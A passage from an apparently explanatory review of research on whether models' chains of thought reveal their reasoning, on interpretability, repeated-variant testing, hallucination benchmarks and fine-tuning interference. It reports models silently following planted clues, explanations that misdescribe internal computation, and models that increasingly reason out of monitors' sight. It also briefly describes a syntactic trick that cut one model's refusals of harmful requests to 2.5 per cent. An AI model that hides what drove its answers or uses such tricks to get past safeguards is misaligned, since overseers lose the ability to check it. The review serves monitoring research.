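| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

On the easy problems, Gemma's written steps had little effect on its answers. It could continue from a false number and still give the right answer nearly every time. On the hard problems, the text often determined the result. The share of errors that never reach the answer roughly corresponds to r, the chance of repair in the compounding formula. That would make r about 0.96 for school mathematics but only 0.59 for hard reasoning, although a model may handle its own mistakes differently from planted ones.

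The tests differ in more than difficulty, however. Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted misleading text in the others, so the type of damage might have produced the pattern. They therefore ran the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic as the hard counterpart to school mathematics. These are the rates at which Gemma went on to a wrong answer:

| Type of damage | School mathematics | Multistep arithmetic |
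|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both types of damage produced more wrong answers on the harder task. The type of damage hardly mattered on the easy task but made a difference of 46 percentage points on the hard one. Jia and Mu explain that changing a number corrupts the calculation only when the task is arithmetic. Changed numbers did less harm than misleading text in two other hard tasks, one on logic and one on counting.

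They also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8 per cent of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the type of damage. These percentages make the question look more settled than it is, because they exclude the variation that the statistical model could not explain and depend on a four-level ranking of difficulty that puts multistep arithmetic alone in the top level. A comparison within the knowledge questions is cleaner, because all 29 subjects had the same four-option format and the same kinds of damage. The rate of error propagation in these subjects ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in a subject called global facts.

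Adding one to a number did about as much harm as more than doubling it. The position of an error mattered more than its size. Errors early in the chain, which have more later steps to affect, led to a wrong answer in 33.5 per cent of cases, compared with 22.5 per cent for errors late in the chain.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, which learned from a reasoning model, propagated far fewer errors than the other two, even though it was less accurate than Gemma on all three tests. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training taught it to check its own work. The comparison is rough, because it uses only 1,603 continuations and excludes chains with fewer than four steps. Excluding those chains may also help explain why the model propagated errors least often on the knowledge questions rather than on school mathematics. But if the effect is real, the strongest models of late 2026, which have had far more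 reasoning training, may catch many more planted errors than Gemma does.

Jia and Mu tested only three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none with 70 billion or more. They used another model to classify most of the unclear outcomes. Among continuations without a propagated error, small changes to that model's instructions moved the share of silent bypass from 4 to 89 per cent, so the split between ignoring an error and correcting it is unreliable. The count of wrong answers was steadier, but the automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong because they were words or letters. When two people checked a random sample by hand, they found error propagation in 24 per cent of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. The order of the three task types stayed the same, with 15 per cent for knowledge questions and none for school mathematics.

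A high rate of silent bypass does not prove that the chain was false. The model may have solved the problem internally by the method it had written down, then ignored the damage to the text because it no longer needed it. Jia and Mu's test shows whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it describes the internal calculation.

In security work, the experiment most closely resembles a case where a wrong statement enters the model's reasoning from outside, such as from an outdated retrieved document or another program's faulty result. Jia and Mu's evidence suggests that such a statement does the most harm when the question is near the limit of the model's ability. Users are also least likely to notice wrong answers to those questions.

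### The steps that look important

Even if a chain as a whole affects the answer, a reader may be unable to tell which parts did so. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a chain before and after each step and letting the model finish it 50 times from each point. They then compared how often it arrived at its original answer:

importance of a step = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from just before it)

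They called a step consequential if they could be confident that it changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In one competition geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences about whether it had made a mistake. One had no effect, while the other uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

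Du and colleagues collected 1,800 answers to mathematics problems from each of three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Consequential steps were rare, making up only 1.8 per cent of all steps in the smallest model's test data. The researchers then asked other language models to read the chains of reasoning and rate the importance of every step. Because the measured values contain random error, even a perfect judge would not get a perfect score, so the researchers calculated the highest score a judge could expect. The strongest judge, with 27 billion parameters, reached about a ninth of that score.

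Training models specifically to find consequential steps helped, mostly when the answer was wrong. Of the half per cent of steps these trained judges considered most important, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in chains that led to wrong answers, but only 8 to 16 per cent were in chains that led to right ones. Some of the steps in the wrong chains may have been easy to find, since the consequential step was often where the model stated its answer.

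The judges were language models, so whether an experienced analyst would do better is unknown. The measure also differs from what readers usually mean by importance, since a step can be essential to an argument and still score zero if the model would have written something equivalent anyway. A judge could therefore correctly identify the crucial premise and still fail the test. The result shows that reading is a poor way to find out where the model's answer was decided, but it does not show that nobody can check an argument by reading it.

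Du and colleagues compared the smallest model's ordinary mode with its reasoning mode. The share of answers that were likely to be correct from the first step onwards was 24 per cent in the ordinary mode and 61 per cent in the reasoning mode. They conclude that in the reasoning mode the model had in effect solved more of the problems before it started writing. The measurement doesn't establish this, because every continuation from the first step included the reasoning still to come. A high probability of a correct answer may mean only that the model could reach it through that later reasoning.

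Their experiment with a planted clue provides stronger evidence. They gave the smallest model, in its reasoning mode, 100 stories about people's behaviour and asked whether each story's writer was in the wrong. When they added a clue suggesting that the writer was not, the share of answers saying so rose from 37 to 95 per cent. The share of answers with at least one reasoning step that affected the answer fell from 58 to 15 per cent. The clue had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began, and even sentences that mentioned the clue often had no effect on it. A model can therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the clue even if the rest of its reasoning has no measurable effect on the answer.

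### Tasks that need written reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from questions that a model could answer without writing anything down. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the chain of thought on such questions may be a justification added afterwards. They argued that the problem shrinks on harder tasks, because a model that cannot reach the answer in a single pass through the network has to do some of the work in the text, where a reader can find it. Their experiments supported this, but covered only Google's Gemini models.

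Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they chose 60 graduate-level science questions that it could answer correctly. A simple clue put a wrong answer in a label next to the question. A complex clue gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. The researchers also recorded how often each model chose that answer without a clue, so they could subtract coincidental matches.

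All 11 models followed the simple clues more often than chance would explain, and in many cases they did not mention the clue. The rate of unmentioned clue use exceeded the rate without a clue by 3 percentage points for two open models, the smallest gap, and by 38 points for GPT-5.5, the largest. With complex clues, the gap fell to nearly zero for most models but was still 5 points for GPT-5.5 and 17 points for Qwen3.5-122B, though Qwen received a different kind of complex clue. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed the complex clues but almost always said so.

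This supports the argument well, but Dhoot and colleagues point out an ambiguity. A model may ignore a complex clue because it can't work it out, or because it is less likely to follow a bad suggestion once it has to reason about it openly. The other experiments also support the argument. Jia and Mu found that the text had more influence on harder tasks, and Du and colleagues found that more answers had consequential steps when the mathematics was harder.

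However, how hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning varies between models. Dhoot and colleagues compared each model's accuracy in working out a clue with and without a chain of thought. When the clue required multiplying large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but that of Opus 4.8 by at most 12. Showing that one model needs to write out a certain kind of reasoning is therefore little evidence that another does. Models also tended to disclose their use of a clue even when they could have worked it out silently. This is encouraging, but the disclosure seems more like a habit than a necessity, and further training could change it.

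The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models are solving harder problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI researchers report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that this ability improves as pretraining makes models better at predicting text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is markedly better at this than earlier Claude models.

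As a result, the chain of thought is likely to be least informative on routine work that is easy for the model. A capable model can probably judge the "backup-svc" login in a single pass, whatever it writes about the fourteen failed attempts. Piecing together an intrusion from thousands of entries on dozens of machines requires far more intermediate results, and the chain of thought is more likely to contain some of them. But a later model may be able to do the same task without writing out its reasoning, so a team would have to repeat the test for each new model.

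### Inside the network

Researchers can sometimes trace reasoning inside the network that never appears in the model's text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model reached 95 by combining the results of parallel routes. One estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5.

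When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. The model had not used this method, but a reader checking the explanation would have found nothing wrong, because the method was valid and the answer was right. The model gave the description after it had answered, so the example applies more to explanations given on request than to chains of thought written before an answer. It shows that a plausible explanation in ordinary language can give a valid way to solve the problem without describing how the network solved it.

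Jia and Mu accept that such tracing can tell real computation from rationalisation, but note that it takes a lot of work and covers one example at a time. The amount of work depends partly on which parts of the network researchers study. For several years, most researchers thought single neurons were the wrong parts to study. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs, and gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models to separate the mixtures and studied those instead.

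Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that they had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, he says the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share. In language models, he thinks a neuron usually starts with one function and develops related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence of letters.

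In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata reported that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure. He warns that the exact percentages for Qwen3-32B depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity a researcher includes.

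Anthropic has since published results that partly support him. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, so a researcher could still read the fact from them together, but not from any single one.

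Critics doubt how much this explains. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of leading models' inner workings at less than 0.01 per cent. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent contradict each other less than they seem to, because knowing each neuron's main function does not explain how millions of neurons combine to produce a judgment.

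The number of active neurons is one reason. Tigges and colleagues, in the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the parts of one model they tested, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in error and compared 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many per token. Larger models may therefore have tidier parts and still take longer to explain. It is also unclear how far the results apply to leading commercial models. Their developers don't publish the architectures, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets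 Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

Information that can be read from a network's internal activity does not necessarily cause its output. Jia and Mu trained simple classifiers on Gemma's internal activity to predict whether it would ignore a damaged step. The best was right 79.4 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points better than always giving the most common answer. They then pushed the model's activity along a direction that one of these classifiers had found, but across 11,556 generated texts this did not reliably turn one behaviour into another. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases of error propagation.

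One of Jia and Mu's classifiers seemed to be 99.9 per cent accurate, but its accuracy fell to 75 per cent when they improved the labels used to train and score it. It had partly learned to recognise the type of damage instead of the model's response to it. An agency that buys a tool for reading a model's internal state would need to know who decided the correct readings, and how.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one can define precisely how well an explanation fits a model. A complete explanation of a single decision, such as the "Yes" that a model gave to the log entry from the foreign address, would show not only which neurons were active but also how strongly each pushed towards "Yes" or "No". It would also have to cover attention, which moves information from one token to another, to show whether the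 decisive information came from the fourteen failed logins, the country or the analyst's remark about the account.

The explanation would then have to make predictions that prove correct when tested. If it attributes the verdict to the failed logins, removing their effect inside the network should change the verdict, while removing the effect of the country should not. The explanation would also have to set a limit on how much anything it left out could have affected this verdict. A rise of 2.9 per cent in average error is weak evidence of such a limit, because the neurons a researcher discards as unimportant on average may determine the verdict on an unusual login. If the model wrote a chain of thought first, the explanation would have to cover every token that affected the verdict. Because the software samples its tokens, even a complete explanation could show only why "Yes" had a probability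 of 0.7, not why it came up in this run.

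## Tests that repeat and vary the same question

A team that can't explain a model's verdict can still check whether the model gives it consistently. Testers ask the same question several times, then reword it, change names or numbers, or add an irrelevant detail. They count how often the model gets every version right. In this invented example, they give a model four versions of each of five log entries and run every version five times.

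| Log entry | Original | Reworded | Server renamed | Irrelevant detail added | All 20 right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | No |
| 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | No |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | No |

The model gives 95 right answers out of 100 but makes no mistakes on only two of the five entries, so it scores 95 per cent by answer and 40 per cent by entry. A test that used only the original wording would have given it a perfect score. The stricter score, by entry, depends on where the five errors fall, and would be 80 per cent if they all concerned the same entry and zero if there were one on each.

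Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train and judge models on sets of related answers, because many faults can't be seen in a single answer. If a model agrees with whatever the analyst believes, each answer may sound sensible, and the fault appears only when two analysts with opposite views ask the same question. Some changes to a question x should not change the answer, which Pres and colleagues write as f(g(x)) = f(x), where g is the change and f gives the model's answer. Other changes should alter the answer in a matching way. For example, renaming a server should not affect the verdict on a successful login, but changing that login to a fifteenth failed attempt should. A good test needs both types of change, because a model that answered "Yes" to everything would pass a test that used only the first type.

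### Easy questions, sixteen times over

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to questions that people find easy. Researchers at Google wrote 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original and three variants. The questions cover 20 skills, such as reversing a string of letters, following a formatting rule or reading a chart, and 316 of the questions include an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question six times without tools.

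The strictest score estimates how often a model would get 16 answers right in a row, four for each question in a family. If c of the six runs on a question were right, the chance that four runs drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

This is the number of ways to choose four correct runs, divided by the 15 ways to choose any four of the six runs. It equals 1 for six correct runs, one third for five and one fifteenth for four. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one incorrect run out of 24 lowers it from 1 to one third.

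| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent on the strict score. Part of the gap for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from refusals, which count as failures and lower its score by 4.4 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, because the models solved at least one question in nearly every family at least once. But one correct answer is weak evidence that a model can solve the rest of a family, and by the researchers' count,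 roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs.

If errors were independent, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better because its errors kept recurring on the same few questions. An error was more likely to recur on the same question than to appear on the others in its family. For the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions.

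Models from different companies also tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one family of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, which accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore less independent than it seems.

Claude Fable 5.2 classified about 73 per cent of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 72 per cent. Reasoning at high rather than low effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a much larger gap on harder visual tasks, such as counting tangled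 loops. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85, while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. These results matter more for satellite images and network diagrams than for text logs.

Kelly and colleagues selected their questions to make models fail. They started from mistakes that people had shared on social media, and kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Variants had to pass a similar test with seven models. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, and models would probably score higher on a random set of equally easy questions. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions weren't selected for those models' mistakes.

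The claim that the questions are easy for people also needs some qualification. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped the questions that fewer than three of them solved. On the remaining originals, people were right 90.8 per cent of the time, less often than the best models on a single try. Nobody asked people to answer the variants or to repeat their answers, so there is no human score to compare with the 86 per cent.

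### When a changed question is a fair test

Tests with altered questions caused disputes in 2024 and 2025, because a drop in accuracy can have several explanations. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changed unimportant details of school mathematics problems, such as the characters' names. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes the reasoning behind such tests. If a problem's logic stays the same, accuracy should too, so a drop suggests that the model is fragile or has learned the published questions too closely. This holds only if the new version is no harder. Changing 20 × 30 to 23 × 37, for example, preserves the logic but makes the arithmetic harder.

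*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzles that researchers could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The study compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with counterparts that did not reason at length. The ordinary models did better on simple puzzles and the reasoning models on moderately hard ones. On the hardest puzzles both kinds failed, however much computation they used.

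Critics soon found flaws in the design. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the starting positions were impossible to solve. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects to measuring difficulty by the number of moves. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a simple rule determines each one. With 15 disks, that is 32,767 moves, so a model with an independent 99.99 per cent chance of getting each move right would complete the list only about 4 per cent of the time.

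When the critics asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and other models wrote one with very high accuracy. This shows that a model's failure to write out a very long answer is poor evidence that it can't reason. But the test was preliminary and covered a single famous puzzle, whose solution appears in many programming textbooks, so it doesn't show that the models could plan in an unfamiliar situation.

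The best models of late 2026 cope well with altered text problems. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent by the strict measure on the mathematical and symbolic families in *Humanity's First Exam*. But 8 per cent of all wrong answers on that test came from missing the changed detail and either solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. A security analyst could see the same error when an incident resembles a famous attack but differs in one decisive detail.

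### Kinds of failure

The survey by Song and colleagues sorts reasoning failures into three kinds:

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | The failure comes from how language models work and affects many tasks | A model that has learned "A is B" does not infer "B is A" |
| Application-specific | The model is weak in one field | It misjudges what another person believes or will do |
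| Robustness | Results change when the question changes slightly | It picks a different option when the options appear in another order |

These kinds of problem overlap. Sensitivity to the order of information, for example, is a robustness problem, but the survey traces it partly to the basic design of the network. The survey reports that the first pieces of information a model reads can have too much influence on its conclusion. An intelligence analyst can check for this by shuffling the reports in a file and asking the model for its estimate again. Much of the survey's evidence concerns models from 2025 or earlier, so it is a better guide to what to test than to how late-2026 models behave.

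A model can also respond to the grammar of a question instead of its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on facts such as which country a city belongs to, using a single grammatical pattern for each topic. When a question kept its topic's usual pattern, the models were right 90 to 94 per cent of the time, even when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. When a question about the same facts used another topic's pattern, the models were right only 40 to 56 per cent of the time. The larger models were no less affected.

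In MIT's news article on the study, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe writes that a model might answer "France" to the nonsensical question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" In the controlled experiment, grammar could outweigh a change in meaning, but when Shaib and colleagues filled the familiar pattern with random words, the models gave the expected answer only 13 to 24 per cent of the time.

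The evidence on commercial models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy in judging the sentiment of short texts fell from 69 to 36 per cent when the pattern came from another task. The researchers call this result speculative because they don't know what OpenAI trained the model on, and they tested no reasoning models. They also found that adding a pattern from a harmless set of reasoning exercises to 1,000 harmful requests cut the refusal rate of one OLMo-2 model from 40 to 2.5 per cent. But patterns from mathematics exercises sometimes made the model refuse more often.

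### Repetition as a remedy

In theory, a majority vote among repeated runs brings large gains if the runs' errors are independent. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, measured the actual gains on 100 school mathematics problems.

| Model | One run | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 90% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 74.3% | 74.3% |
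| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 86% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 99% | 98% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain with five runs was statistically significant, and one such result among eight comparisons could easily be due to chance. An earlier model had gained far more on the same collection of problems, with its accuracy rising from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent with 40 runs. Voting over 20 runs corrected 18 of GPT-5.2's 22 initial errors but also replaced 10 of its 78 initially right answers with wrong ones.

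To measure faithfulness, Mehta also asked each model for the answer alone. If it gave the same answer without writing out any reasoning, the reasoning counted as unfaithful, because the model had apparently not needed it. By this measure, voting did not make any model significantly less faithful. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.27 with one run to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with 20. Mehta suggests that the model overthinks when it has to produce several lines of reasoning. But the model can't see one run while writing another, so the number of runs should not affect how it reasons in any of them. Swings this large probably point to a fault in the measurement.

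The measure is also crude. It will make a model that can do school arithmetic in a single pass seem unfaithful even if its written steps are accurate, and make one that makes a random slip seem faithful. The study is therefore weak evidence that voting does not harm faithfulness. Voting certainly takes five or 20 times as much computation and gives the reader more to check, since several chains of thought may support the same answer for different reasons.

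### Invented facts

A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by describing a nonexistent thing whenever someone asks about it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) set out to measure such hallucinations, which they define as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it is given. An outdated answer that matches the training data is therefore a factual error but not a hallucination.

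They tested 13 models, all from 2024, on three new tasks. One consists of 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, and another asks for longer answers, which software splits into separate claims and checks against Wikipedia. The third asks about invented animals, plants, medicines, businesses and other things, which the model should decline to describe. These are some of the results for the first and third tasks:

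| Model | Declined the Wikipedia question | Wrong when it answered | Right, out of all questions | Accepted an invented thing as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 52.6% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8% | 26.8% | 31.6% | 6.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 56.2% | 19.0% | 36.9% |

A hallucination rate means little without the task and the refusal rate. GPT-4o's 45 per cent covers only the questions it tried to answer, many of them on obscure subjects and all without documents to consult, so it is not the share of false statements in the model's ordinary work. In a separate test that Bang and colleagues cite, GPT-4o hallucinated at a rate of only 1.5 per cent when summarising a document it was given. Llama had a lower rate than GPT-4o on the Wikipedia questions, but it declined more than half of them and gave far fewer right answers.

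All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages should not guide decisions about current systems. The method is still useful because the software writes new questions for every evaluation, which a model can't have memorised. A cyber defence team could do the same with invented malware names and count how often the model describes a program that does not exist.

### From test questions to real cases

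The questions that reach an analyst don't come from a fixed list, so a score on a public test can't be carried over to security work. A team can instead draw closed cases at random from its own files and write a family of several versions of each. By the 3/n rule, a model that passed all 136 families, as many as in *Humanity's First Exam*, could still fail on up to 2.2 per cent of such families. Running each family more times would not lower that figure.

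Writing fair variants is hard. Kelly and colleagues set aside the questions that people found difficult, then discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families because of ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, variants that changed the task or problems with the automatic grading. Security cases leave more room for such mistakes. Changing the account name "backup-svc" to "j.smith" may change the right verdict on the 03:12 login, because an employee, unlike a backup program, may travel abroad. Someone who knows the network has to decide which changes should affect the verdict.

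Testers can use some of these methods even when nobody knows the right answer because, as Pres and colleagues point out, people can often judge whether two answers are consistent without an outside source of truth. An analyst who asks a model what a foreign government intends can repeat the question with the reports in a different order, or with the analyst's own opinion removed from the prompt. If the estimate changes, something irrelevant has influenced it and a person should review the case. An estimate that stays the same may still be wrong.

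These tests offer the least assurance against an attacker. In most of the families where the 12 best models made any errors, all the errors came from one of the four versions. A team that tested only the other three would have seen no errors and missed the one version an attacker needs.

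## Experiments on adding new knowledge to a model

Knowledge interference is the damage that learning new facts can do to a model's existing knowledge. Suppose a model has learned that FileGate, an invented file-transfer program, has a security flaw in every version up to 4.2. The maker then discovers that the flaw extends to version 4.5, and a security team wants to correct the model.

### How a change to one fact spreads

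The correction should change several answers. A server running FileGate 4.4 now needs a patch, and last month's upgrade from 4.1 to 4.4 did not solve the problem. Answers about FileGate's maker, FileGate's other flaws and FilePort, an invented competitor, should not change.

Ordinary training does nothing to enforce that boundary. It measures the model's error on the new text and adjusts the parameters to reduce it, so facts that are absent from the text have no influence on the adjustment. For a small adjustment, the effect on an old fact is roughly

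change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the size of the adjustment, and each g lists how fast the error on one fact would rise as each parameter increases. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is zero if the two facts depend on different parameters. If they need opposite changes to the parameters they share, the sum is negative and the error on the old fact rises.

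A toy model with two parameters shows the effect. It represents each product by two numbers, multiplies them by the parameters (4.2 and 2.4 at the start) and adds the results to get the last vulnerable version.

| Product | Numbers | Before | After training on FileGate | After training on FileGate and FilePort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FileGate | 1, 0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| FilePort | 0.8, 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.04 | 4.8 |
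| A printer driver | 0, 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Training on FileGate alone raises the first parameter to 4.5. FilePort depends partly on the same parameter, so the model now wrongly treats FilePort 5.0 as vulnerable. Adding FilePort to the training data corrects this error by lowering the second parameter to 2.0, but that change makes the answer about the printer driver wrong.

A third parameter would leave room for all three facts. Real models have billions of parameters, so they may forget for some reason other than a shortage of room. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tested this by giving some invented places ordinary-looking names and others random codes. After learning that a town called "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Linking the code "Loc_fcfb42" to Greece had no such effect, and forgetting stayed near zero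 even with a million new facts of that kind. This suggests that overlap between similar facts is the main cause, because a shortage of room would have caused damage in both cases.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

The standard experiment comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked Google's PaLM 2 each question many times to find out which facts it already knew. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on others. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its test accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how many of these it had learned.

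The length of training made a large difference. When training stopped at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, a version trained only on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the test questions it had reliably known. After 50 passes, it correctly answered only 55.8 per cent. A version trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98 per cent in both cases. Stopping early therefore prevented most of the damage, but largely because the model had not yet learned the new facts.

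PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the 2026 study with the invented towns found the same pattern in newer open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

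They also tested two remedies. Training only the attention layers preserved the old facts but taught the model just 1 per cent of the new ones. That may suit a team teaching the model a report format, but it is useless for correcting FileGate's version numbers. The other remedy, self-distillation, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalises the model when its probabilities differ from the copy's. This reduced the loss to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Much of the interference is therefore avoidable, at least in small models.

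In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined where the errors appear. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university, and taught a small model the facts about 2,000 of them. They then fine-tuned the model on birth-year questions about people it had never encountered and on other questions about people it knew. Its accuracy on birth years it had known fell from 54.9 to 25.2 per cent, while its accuracy on death years fell only from 65.0 to 61.8 per cent.

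The same number of new facts did much less damage when the training data also contained known facts of the same kind. A monthly training file of only newly discovered vulnerabilities would therefore be the more harmful kind. Ending the training with a small batch of known facts also undid much of the damage.

Errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. When Dang and colleagues trained the model on one reasoning task with unknown facts, performance fell by 16.6 per cent on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 per cent on questions with the same meaning in different words. Advisories about software flaws are often nearly identical apart from the product and version, so an update about FileGate could easily cause errors in answers about FilePort.

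In a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, accuracy on the affected kind of fact still fell by about 74 per cent of its original level, although the training settings differed. The models in these experiments had learned about the invented people only shortly before, and such knowledge may be easier to damage than facts from the original training. When Dang and colleagues repeated the main experiment on the small model with real facts, accuracy fell by 37 per cent.

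### Adding facts through an adapter

Many teams fine-tune with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original parameters W₀ fixed and trains two small tables of numbers, B and A:

W = W₀ + BA

Removing BA restores the original model exactly. But while BA is in place, every input passes through the combined parameters W, so the adapter can still interfere with old knowledge.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They wrote 21,036 questions from a public database and asked each one with ten different sets of worked examples. They classed the 14,373 questions the model never answered correctly as unknown, the 2,732 it always answered correctly as highly known, and the 3,931 it sometimes answered correctly as maybe known.

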